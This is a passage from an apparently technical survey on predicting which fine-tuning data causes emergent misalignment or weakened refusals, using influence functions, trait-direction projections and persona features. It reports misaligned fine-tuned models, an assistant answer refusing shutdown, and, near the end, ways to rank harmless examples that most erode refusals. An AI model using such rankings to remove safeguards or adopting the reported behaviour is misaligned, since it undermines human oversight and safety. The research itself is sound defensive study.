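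$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

The rightmost term, the gradient of the training loss, is the direction in which the loss on this example rises fastest. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data. It makes the change in weights smaller in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because even a small move there makes the model worse on the other examples, and larger where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient of the behavior measure then converts the change in weights into a change in behavior.

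Suppose a model has only two weights. Let $f$ be its loss on an unwanted answer, so a negative score means an example makes that answer more likely. The gradient of $f$ is $(1, 1)$. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, so its inverse is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 2.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the training loss | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times the inverse Hessian | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
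| Score with the Hessian | -1 | -2 |
| Score without the Hessian | -2 | -1 |

Example A has the larger gradient, but it points in a direction of high curvature, where the weights move little. Example B's gradient is half as large but points in a direction of low curvature, so the weights move further and B does twice as much damage as A. A developer who ranked the examples without the Hessian, which measures this curvature, would remove A instead of B.

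### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, that means about 280 trillion entries, so nobody can store or invert the Hessian of a whole language model. The Hessian may not have an inverse at all. Large networks have many equally good minima, so the loss is flat in some directions, and developers usually stop training before reaching any minimum.

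Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, got around this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They replaced the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that an inverse always exists. They approximated the matrix with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, both matrices are also 4,096 by 4,096, which a computer can invert easily. Finally, EK-FAC corrects the estimated amount of curvature along each of the resulting directions.

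Grosse and colleagues benchmarked the scores against the effect of training an already trained model a little more on one example, with a penalty for moving away from where it started. They did not use real retraining, which would have taken too much compute and which influence functions had matched poorly in earlier work on neural networks. On an 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC matched the benchmark about as well as a far slower method did, and better than scores computed without a Hessian.

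Damping can undo the benefit of using the Hessian. In the two-weight example, adding 1 to both curvatures gives A and B the same score, -0.67. With any more damping, A ranks first again, as it does without the Hessian. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, argue that this usually happens in models fine-tuned with LoRA, because most directions have almost no curvature of their own. The damping then dominates, and the inverse Hessian does little more than rescale the gradients. They illustrate this with simulated matrices, but in their tests on real models, methods with and without a Hessian often performed similarly.

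### Before and after training

Influence functions assume a model that has finished training on the dataset, which is too late for someone who wants to screen the data first. Researchers also usually compute the gradient of the behavior measure on unwanted answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. A well-behaved starting model gives very few of these answers, so somebody has to write them or take them from another model.

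A forecaster can compute both gradients at the starting weights $\theta_0$ instead, but the result means something different. The starting weights are not a minimum for the new data, so the derivation above no longer applies. What remains is the effect of one small training step of size $\eta$ on the example:

$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\,\nabla f(\theta_0)^\top\,\nabla L(z, \theta_0).$$

This is the score without the Hessian. In the two-weight example, it ranks A first, which is correct for the first step, even though B has the larger effect once training reaches a minimum. Both gradients also change as the weights move, and curvature can cause later steps to move the model toward a behavior that the first step did not affect.

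*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes TracIn, which takes the dot product between the gradients of a training example and a test example at several training checkpoints, then adds these up, weighted by the learning rate. LESS, a variant for instruction data, uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients instead, so that long answers do not dominate just because their gradients are large. But the later checkpoints don't exist until the model has been trained.

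A forecaster who uses only the starting weights loses more accuracy the further fine-tuning moves them. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) argues that they move little, so it is reasonable to treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear model around the starting point. The paper also rejects as unrealistic the assumption that fine-tuning ends at a strict minimum, an objection that applies to the classical influence function formula too.

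Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a score of this kind on emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each prompt in a set, Nadaf paired a misaligned answer with an aligned one and measured the margin, the gap in log-probability between the two. The score was how much the first training step on a dataset would change each prompt's margin. Across 75 groups of prompts, the score's correlation with the actual change in margin was 0.77 to 0.80 at every checkpoint from step 20 to step 375.

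The scores mostly identified prompts whose margins move easily whatever the model learns, so that result is weaker evidence of a successful forecast from the starting weights than it looks. Across prompts, the scores for insecure code and for the same code with an educational framing had a correlation of 0.99. Knowing which old answers break easily also accounted for most of the success in predicting forgetting. Insecure code scored about 7% higher than the educational version, but ordinary chat data scored higher than insecure code, with a cosine of 0.0233 against 0.0192, so a developer who compared datasets this way would have rejected the chat data first.

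The small difference between the two versions of the code did not show up in the trained models' answers, either. An LLM judge found 1.8% to 5.2% of answers misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Emergent misalignment was weak in this model, so there was little for the score to predict. Still, the experiment provides little evidence that one step from the starting weights can distinguish a dangerous dataset from a safe one.

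At the other extreme, a researcher can differentiate through the entire training run. The result, called a metagradient, measures how the finished model's output depends on the weight each example had throughout training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that computing a metagradient takes about as much compute as training, and that a single one can then be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) reports near-exact predictions with this approach, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applied metagradients to models with up to 2 billion parameters, in part to select data for instruction fine-tuning. Metagradients remove most of the approximation error, but they require a full training run, so the developer learns which examples to drop only after training a first model.

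### Fitting a formula to many retrained models

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, avoided gradients altogether. They trained an image classifier many times on random subsets of its training data, recorded how each version did on a given test image, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{predicted output} = w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i.$$

Here $S$ is the subset, and $w_i$ is the amount that training example $i$ adds when it is in $S$. Suppose the formula for an unwanted answer has a baseline of 5, and three examples have weights of 20, 10 and -5. Training on the first and third should give 20, and training on all three should give 30.

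Surprisingly, this simple method works for a deep network, with a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and actual outputs on new random training subsets. The predictions also remained informative for deliberately chosen subsets. For half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the researchers could make the classifier misclassify the image by removing fewer than 200 chosen training images out of 50,000.

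Each weight in a datamodel reflects many training runs, so the datamodel describes what a training recipe tends to produce, whereas an influence score is specific to one trained model. This would be an advantage for studying emergent misalignment, which can appear under one random seed and not another.

Fitting a datamodel takes too much compute for most purposes. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each took 17 seconds on one GPU, for a total of about 59 GPU-days. If fine-tuning a language model took one GPU-hour, the same number of runs would take 34 GPU-years. A datamodel's predictions also depend only on which examples are present, not on what they contain. It can predict the effect of removing part of the dataset it was fitted on, but it can't be used on a new dataset, because it has no weights for the new examples.

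### Which bad advice does the damage

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to test whether some harmful examples contribute more to emergent misalignment than others, and checked the answer by retraining. Earlier work had mostly treated harmful examples as interchangeable.

Paulo and colleagues trained on 5,900 examples from each of three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. Their main model was OLMo 3 7B, and they repeated part of the work on ten Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. After fine-tuning with LoRA, they asked every model 44 questions, ten times each. The questions included what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to put out burning oil. A larger Qwen model rated the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment, and the researchers counted anything below 3 as misaligned.

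Paulo and colleagues computed the behavior gradient from the same answers, weighting each answer's gradient by its rating minus the average rating for that question. Misaligned and aligned answers therefore had weights of opposite sign, and whatever they had in common, such as being in English or giving advice, largely canceled out. The researchers then ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and, separately, with the cosine between gradients, both at the last checkpoint. For comparison, they also ranked the examples by harmfulness using WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe requests and answers.

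For every subset they tested, they trained 12 models, with four random initializations and three orderings of the data. Removing a fifth of the career advice had these effects:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% most influential | about 40% |
| The 20% least influential | almost 55% |
| The 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
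| The 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

So the examples do differ in ways that the scores captured but a harmfulness rating missed. The results were similar for the other two datasets, and changed little when Paulo and colleagues repeated examples to make up for the shorter training. Neither an example's length nor the model's loss on it predicted much.

Paulo and colleagues split the dataset into ten equal parts by influence score and trained on one part at a time. Misalignment generally rose with influence, including across the middle of the ranking, though not at every step. Compared with a random tenth, the top tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher and the bottom tenth about 20 points lower.

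Filtering was a weak remedy. After the worst fifth of the career data was removed, the model would still give misaligned answers 40% of the time. The low-influence examples that remain are also bad advice, and a small number of them is enough to cause misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The theory behind the scores estimates a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members, but the effects don't add up if 295 examples do as much as 5,900. The scores can still rank examples usefully, but their total can't be used to predict the misalignment rate.

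Examples may differ in influence partly because some teach the task better than others. Models trained on the least influential 20% also gave bad advice less often within the dataset's own subject, slightly under 80% compared with about 95%. Filtering by influence may therefore weaken everything the dataset teaches, as well as narrow its effect.

Filtering did more when only half of the dataset was bad. Training on the 20% of examples with the lowest influence produced a model with no misalignment, while training on a random 20% still produced misalignment. Filtering with WildGuard also prevented misalignment, and WildGuard was almost perfect at telling good advice from bad. EK-FAC was worse at telling them apart, ranking a bad example above a good one about 92% of the time, yet removing the examples it ranked highest left the model slightly less misaligned than filtering with WildGuard did.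 For a developer with a mixed dataset, a good classifier would work nearly as well as EK-FAC and can run before training.

The Hessian mattered little here. EK-FAC was only slightly better than the cosine between gradients, which is much faster to compute. This fits Li, Zhao and colleagues' argument about damping, but it could also mean that curvature varies little between the directions that matter for bad advice.

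All these scores came from models that had already gone through the fine-tuning. One way to get them earlier would be to fine-tune a small model first and use its scores to clean the data for a large one. Paulo and colleagues found that scores carry over only partly to other models. Filtering OLMo's data by another model's scores generally had less effect than filtering by OLMo's own. The rank correlation of the scores was 0.75 to 0.85 between two OLMo runs with different random seeds. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. The correlation was not clearly higher between models from the same family than between models from different families.

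### Shared wording or shared meaning

A common objection is that influence scores pick out examples that look like the unwanted answer and miss those that teach the unwanted behavior. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, cite earlier work in which BM25, a search formula based on shared words, rivaled influence methods at tracing a fact to its source in the training data. They give an example of their own as well. A fine-tuned model had recommended violent revenge in an answer that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. The features of the training data with the most influence on it concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. (They propose using the gradient of a trait direction in place of the gradient of the answer.)

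Li, Zhao and colleagues found a more basic failure. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful requests with harmful answers, mixed with harmless examples. They then took new harmful answers from the model and checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was harmful. With 20 harmless examples in the mix, it was harmful in 92.5% to 95% of cases, depending on the method. With 230, it was harmful in only 0.1% to 7.3% of cases, below the 8% expected from picking at random. The simpler method of comparing the model's internal representations of the new answer and the training example succeeded in 97.7% of cases.

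In the paper's example, the model had explained how to commit insider trading. The influence methods traced this to an answer about recycling paper or one about linear regression, while the comparison of representations found one about stealing someone's identity. The answers found by the influence methods have little in common with the insider-trading answer in wording or meaning, so this looks more like noise than word matching. The successful match began with the same words as the query, "Give step-by-step instructions", so similar phrasing may have helped the comparison of representations.

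They also argue that changes in the weights poorly predict changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data changed the weights by about the same amount, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This argument is weaker than it seems, because an influence score depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, and two changes of the same size can have opposite effects.

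The model's size may explain part of the objection. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced an answer in which an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages shared only words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing"; one was about bishops in colonial America. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Even in the larger model, a passage had almost no influence if its key phrases were in the opposite order from the query. This may reflect how language models learn rather than a flaw in the scores.

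The choice of query matters too. Li, Zhao and colleagues scored examples against one answer at a time, so any accidental feature of that answer could affect the result. Paulo and colleagues combined 440 answers and contrasted the misaligned ones with the aligned ones. Even when they used only questions about the model's persona and worldview, their scores predicted which examples would lead to dangerous safety advice, so the scores probably don't depend on the vocabulary of particular questions.

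Sensitivity to form is not necessarily a mistake. Li, Dai and colleagues' reformatting experiments suggest that emergent misalignment spreads partly through surface resemblance. If it does, an accurate score has to increase with surface resemblance.

The retraining experiments show that the high-scoring examples matter, but not why. Paulo and colleagues had an LLM judge rate the examples on five qualities and found that influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong. Selecting data by these ratings worked less well than selecting it by influence. One high-scoring answer told someone returning to work in customer service to explain the gap by claiming to have been an undercover agent. A low-scoring one merely recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Six of the ten highly influential answers that Paulo and colleagues print also contain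 "solely", "only" or "exclusively", while none of the ten least influential ones do. Those words could be a sign of the overconfidence that causes the harm, or the model could be learning from the phrasing itself. Rewriting the influential answers in milder language, with the same bad advice, and training on them again would help distinguish these two explanations.

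## Projecting the data onto trait directions

An influence score requires a gradient for every training example, and usually a model that has already been fine-tuned. Projecting the data onto a trait direction requires neither, so a developer can do it before training. The developer builds the direction from the starting model, runs the dataset's answers through that model, and measures how far the resulting activations lie along the direction. But somebody has to name the trait, and the projection leaves out nearly everything about how training changes the weights.

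### Making a direction from contrasting answers

To build a direction for "evil", a researcher puts the same questions to the model under two opposite instructions, one to behave in an evil way and one to be harmless. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers per trait. One question was what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash, to which an evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. An LLM judge rated each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded answers that failed either test. They then recorded the model's activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of each answer. The direction is the difference between the averages of the two sets:

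$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}.$$

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the average is (5, 5) for the evil answers and (2, 1) for the harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the questions' subjects, but not other differences that accompany the trait. If the evil answers are also blunter, the direction will partly track bluntness.

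Researchers usually check a direction by steering, which means adding it to the activations and seeing whether the trait appears, as Mukherjee and colleagues did. Steering also helps them choose the layer. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to build directions for 53 traits in two open models. The best layer for steering was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Trying every combination of layer and steering strength took almost ten hours per trait on one GPU with Qwen3-8B. That is a lot of compute for 53 traits, but the developer can reuse the directions on every dataset meant for the same model.

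### Scoring an answer against the model's own

The simplest score for a training answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is its raw projection, $v^\top h(x, y)$, where $h$ is the average activation over the answer. But an answer can score high simply because the prompt calls for it. A sympathetic reply to a grieving user may lie far along a flattery direction even if the model would have written the same thing. The projection difference therefore subtracts the projection of the model's own answer, $y'$:

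$$v^\top\left[h(x, y) - h(x, y')\right].$$

Kowal and colleagues credit this score to *Persona Vectors* (2025), in which Runjin Chen and colleagues used trait directions to identify data that would give a model an unwanted trait. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), two training answers might score as follows:

| | Activation of the dataset's answer | Activation of the model's own answer | Raw projection | Projection difference |
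|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | 4.0 | 0 |

For answer A, the raw projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the model's own answer would have scored 2.0. Answer B shows more of the trait, but the answer the model would have given anyway does too, so training on B should change little. One reason to expect this is that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over answers sampled from the model itself, so a first training step on such answers doesn't push the weights in any consistent direction.

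That guarantee holds only for the first step. Chen, Razin and colleagues saw severe forgetting when they trained a model on answers that its original version had written. A difference of zero along one direction also does not rule out differences along others. B and the model's answer have identical activations here, but two real answers could be equally flattering and differ in honesty.

Averaging the differences gives a score for the whole dataset, 0.3 in this case. A dataset in which every answer is slightly bad can have the same score as one in which a few answers are terrible.

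### From influence to projection

Projection difference looks like a rule of thumb, but Kowal and colleagues reach it from the influence function by a series of simplifications. They begin by changing how the influence function measures behavior. In place of the model's loss on one unwanted answer, they use the projection of a test text onto the trait direction, $f_v = v^\top h(x_{\text{test}})$. They call the result Concept Influence:

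$$I_v(z) = -\nabla f_v^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

A positive score means that training on example $z$ should increase the trait. (Kowal and colleagues drop the minus sign partway through their derivation, but a second sign change in the last step makes up for it.) Concept Influence is meant to keep accidental details of the unwanted answer from affecting the ranking. For the answer recommending violent revenge, it picked out data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, whereas ordinary influence scores had picked out irrelevant subjects such as tax relief.

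Kowal and colleagues then set the Hessian to the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. This can rank examples wrongly, as in the earlier case with two weights, though it made little difference to Paulo and colleagues' rankings.

The chain rule then splits each gradient into the effect of the weights on the activations and the effect of the activations on the result:

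$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top J_{\text{test}}\, J_z^\top\, g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations on the training text, so $-g$ is the push that training gives those activations. The Jacobians $J_z$ and $J_{\text{test}}$ measure how the activations on the training text and the test text respond to each weight. Their product determines how much of the push carries over from the training text to the test text. Kowal and colleagues also set this product to the identity matrix, which leaves $-v^\top g$.

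This step loses the most information because it assumes that every push carries over unchanged to every other prompt, which removes the test text from the formula. Somebody forecasting side effects needs to know whether a change learned on one kind of text spreads to another. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and two examples push the activations by (1, 0) and (0, 1). The simplified scores are 0.6 and 0.8. If 90% of a push on the first number carries over to the test text but only 10% of a push on the second does, the real effects are 0.54 and 0.08, so the simplified scores rank the two examples in the wrong order.

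Finally, they replace $-g$ with the difference between the activations of the dataset's answer and those of the model's own. They reason that a large gradient goes with a large difference. This is often true, but the gradient depends on how improbable the model finds the answer, while the difference depends on how the two finished texts read. One very surprising word in a 300-word answer can produce a large gradient but barely change the average activation over all the words. Sun and colleagues found that such words are the ones likely to turn up later in unrelated answers. The difference also depends on which answer the model happens to produce.

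The raw projection, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter, leaves out the model's answer. It requires no text generation but would rank answer B above answer A.

### Testing the rankings by retraining

Kowal and colleagues compared all four scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four datasets: answers to political survey questions, medical advice, code, and grade-school math. Half of the answers in each dataset were sound and half were bad. The bad ones included bigoted opinions with made-up statistics, advice to skip insulin doses, code with security holes, and wrong sums. They fine-tuned the models on each dataset with LoRA and had an LLM judge rate the answers to test questions from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user). Then they ranked the training examples with each method, removed the top or bottom examples, and trained again.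 If a ranking is good, removing the top examples should make the model less evil, and removing the bottom ones should make it more evil.

| Method | Requires | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | Starting model, direction | 57 | Good on opinions and medical advice; sometimes failed completely on math |
| Projection difference | The same, plus the model's own answers | 142 | Best for sycophancy in Qwen on opinions and medical advice; unreliable on math |
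| Concept Influence | Fine-tuned model, gradients, Hessian, direction | 1,170 | Best for evil in Qwen on all four datasets |
| Influence function | Fine-tuned model, gradients, Hessian | 1,161 | Worse than Concept Influence throughout; better than projection on math for evil in Qwen |

In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse for both traits than the methods that use a direction. Training on the top 10% to 20% of examples sometimes made a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. With the code dataset, Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on all the examples and roughly ten times higher after training on those chosen by influence.

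The times exclude calculating the inverse Hessian, so they understate the advantage of projection. At these rates, a dataset of 100,000 examples would take about 1.6 hours with raw projection, 4 hours with projection difference, and 32 hours with either gradient method. Most of the extra time for projection difference is spent generating the model's own answers.

The comparison also gave the gradient methods information that a forecaster would not have, because Kowal and colleagues computed the behavior gradients on the worst answers from the model they had already fine-tuned. The projections needed only the starting model, so it is impressive that they came close to the gradient methods on several datasets.

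In another respect, the test was easy because half of each dataset was openly bad. A competent reader could pick out advice to skip insulin without looking at any activations. On Paulo and colleagues' mixed dataset, a ready-made classifier of harmful text did almost as well as influence scores. Kowal and colleagues compared their four methods only with one another, so it is unclear how much a projection adds to reading the data.

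Projection's failure on math matters more for predicting side effects than its success on medical advice, because the bad answers in the math dataset looked least like the behavior they caused. A wrong sum doesn't seem evil, so it may lie no further along an evil direction than the right one, but training on enough wrong sums can still make a model somewhat more evil. Projection drops the Jacobians, which the gradient methods keep and which describe how a change on math problems would affect other subjects.

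Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers. About 2% to 3% of it is toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base, a model with no training as an assistant, on the English part. Its score on a multi-turn instruction-following test rose from 38 to 67, and its evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. They then fine-tuned the base model on only the examples that each method ranked safest. Raw projection did best overall. Trained on the 5% of the data that it ranked safest, the model still scored 67 on instructions and had an evil score of 0.8.

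This comes close to keeping the benefit of a dataset while avoiding most of the side effect, which is what a developer wants from screening. But the side effect was less than two points on a 100-point scale, and the evil score rose with the amount of data, so part of the improvement probably comes from training on less data. Oddly, the cruder projection worked better. This may be because a model with no assistant training gives such erratic answers to chat prompts that subtracting them adds noise.

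### Persona features

A sparse autoencoder supplies many directions, so nobody has to name a trait first. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained one with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code, then measured how much each feature's activation changed on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation rose most, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment.

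The strongest feature, "toxic persona," is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. A developer who screens with a single "evil" direction might therefore miss some of what a model learns from bad advice.

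The researchers also mixed good and bad answers in different proportions. Misalignment appeared in their tests once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. This is a useful early warning, but it is not a forecast from the data, because the researchers measured the feature in models they had already fine-tuned. The thresholds also complicate the use of an average projection, since going from 5% to 10% bad code would double the dataset's excess projection over clean code and leave measured misalignment at zero.

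To see whether they could have found the features without knowing what had gone wrong, the researchers repeated the first step with the fine-tuning data in place of the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the 100 that rose most, and a person could read 100 descriptions. The researchers still needed the misalignment tests to show which of those features affected behavior. They describe their case as relatively easy because the misbehavior was known, frequent and simple to grade.

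Kowal and colleagues went further in a toy experiment, training a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a certain tag appeared. They then looked for features that had emerged only through that training, so their method also required a trained model. Without using the tag or the hostile text, they ranked the training examples to find those responsible, with an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a random order.

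A feature can also be active in data that doesn't cause the behavior associated with it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced persona features in four open models back to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written about the same content did. A score based only on how villainous a text reads would flag both datasets, and so would be wrong about the web documents. Some of the relevant features may also become less active rather than more active. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, links emergent misalignment to features of the ordinary helpful assistant as well.

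### Whether training follows the direction

There is good evidence that persona directions play a part in how misalignment spreads. Nadaf removed a small set of these directions from the activations on every pass during fine-tuning, and the model showed no broad misalignment afterwards. Removing the same number of random directions left the misalignment rate at 27.5%. The persona directions overlapped considerably with a direction for ordinary assistant behavior, but removing only the part that did not overlap prevented misalignment just as well.

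A dataset's projection may not predict what training will do, because the result can also depend on the training method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 twice on the same insecure code. With LoRA, the model's activations moved toward the misaligned persona (a cosine of 0.11) and 3.41% of its answers were misaligned. When training updated all the weights, the activations moved away from the persona (-0.10) and 0.34% of answers were misaligned. Random directions gave a cosine of about zero, so these small cosines probably reflect real shifts. Both runs used the same data and starting model, so the projection difference computed before training is the same for both and can't correctly predict two opposite shifts.

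The paper suggests that LoRA gives the model too little freedom to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so the model falls back on a persona it already has. If so, full fine-tuning should generally be safer, but *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found the opposite in a Qwen model trained on subtle misinformation. The model was misaligned 12% to 18% of the time with LoRA and 28% to 34% with full fine-tuning.

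The size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. The same paper varied the rank of the LoRA correction from 4 to 128. The activations moved in nearly the same direction each time, with cosines of at least 0.89, but the rate of misaligned answers rose from 7% to 29%. A projection made before training might get the direction right for all of these runs and still not distinguish a mild effect from a serious one. To convert a projection score into an expected rate, a developer would have to calibrate the score on earlier runs with the same settings.

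Li and colleagues question whether misalignment has a single direction. They extracted misalignment directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (an average cosine of 0.77), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (-0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.28%. This suggests that a direction that works for advice may fail for code. The result doesn't directly refute projection difference, because these directions came from fine-tuned models and not from contrasting instructions.

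They also tested how well such a direction predicts changes in the model's answers when a question is paraphrased or has a few random tokens added at the end. Across six combinations of model and change to the question, the rank correlation ranged from -0.06 to 0.69. A direction fitted by regression to the evil ratings of the fine-tuned model did better, at 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting that direction requires first fine-tuning the model and grading its answers, which screening is meant to avoid.

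These tests concern which examples or prompts are worst, but a developer choosing between datasets wants to know which dataset is worst. The 6,575 small datasets that Ye and colleagues released, with measured side effects, would be a demanding test of whether projection can show this. One contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Projection would reveal this side effect, which readers miss, if the dataset's answers lie further along a distress direction than the model's own answers. If they don't, the method would fail on the kind of data for which developers most need it.

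### Missing and shifting directions

Some traits have no direction because the model refuses to produce the examples needed to compute one. When Zeng and colleagues instructed gpt-oss-20b to be evil, it refused, so they had no evil answers to contrast with the harmless ones. They instead computed the direction in a publicly available version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding that direction to the original model produced an evil score of about 62 out of 100 at the best layer. A developer can therefore take a direction from a related model that doesn't refuse, if one exists. Besides evil, five of the 53 traits in gpt-oss-20b and one in Qwen3-8B had no direction that worked for steering.

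Zeng and colleagues classed 24 of the 53 traits as already present in Qwen3-8B and 29 as already present in gpt-oss-20b, including being ethical, collaborative and aware of context. Adding more of the direction barely changed these traits because they were already near the top of the scale. The danger for a developer is that fine-tuning will weaken them. A strongly negative projection difference might predict this, but Zeng and colleagues did not systematically test what happens when the direction is subtracted. A developer also can't assume that a move away from one trait is a move toward its opposite. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 24 traits, one at a time, and found that pairs with opposite effects on behavior did not move its activations in opposite directions, even after allowing for a drift common to all the runs.

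Directions also shift as a model trains. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits through the general training of OLMo 3 7B and found usable directions within the first 0.22% of that training. These early directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but adding them to the finished assistant model still brought out the traits. This suggests that a direction built before a short fine-tuning run should remain usable afterward, because such a run changes a model far less than the rest of its general training does.

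Still, a vector that works for steering can be too inaccurate for ranking datasets. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the right direction has only 9% of its squared length along it. In steering, a researcher can add more of the vector until the trait appears. When the same vector is used to score a dataset, the other 91% adds unrelated differences between answers to the scores, and multiplying the scores by a constant does not remove them. The direction also depends on how the researcher elicits the trait, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different methods bring out different aspects of it. Two developers could build working directions for "evil", one from stories about a cruel character and one from instructions to an assistant, and rank the same dataset differently.

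## Ordinary data that weakens a model's refusals

Most of the datasets used to test influence scores and projections contained answers that a careful reader would object to. But fine-tuning can also undo part of a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, even if every new example is harmless.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that ordinary data can weaken the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 everyday instructions with answers, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. An LLM judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly, a similar collection, had a slightly smaller effect.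 Filtering the data for harmful content can't prevent this, because it contains hardly any. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more.

### Ranking harmless examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others, and whether a developer could find them before training. They tried two rankings. One compares the model's activation at the end of each answer with its activations on known harmful answers. The other uses gradients at the starting weights, as in the first-order influence score:

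$$s(z) = g(z)^\top \bar{g}_{\text{harm}} - g(z)^\top \bar{g}_{\text{safe}}.$$

Here $g(z)$ is the gradient of the training example $z$, scaled so that short answers don't dominate. $\bar{g}_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient of harmful answers to a few harmful requests, and $\bar{g}_{\text{safe}}$ is the average for safe answers to the same requests. A training step on a high-scoring example should make harmful answers more likely relative to safe ones.

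Without the subtraction, the lowest-ranked examples in both collections did more damage than the highest-ranked. The subtraction is probably needed because, as with trait directions, it cancels what the harmful and safe answers have in common.

He et al. checked the rankings by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples at a time and giving each fine-tuned model 520 harmful requests. The original model never complied fully. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models did, averaged over five runs.

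| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 ranked highest by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 ranked highest by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 ranked lowest by gradients | 3.8% | 17.5% |
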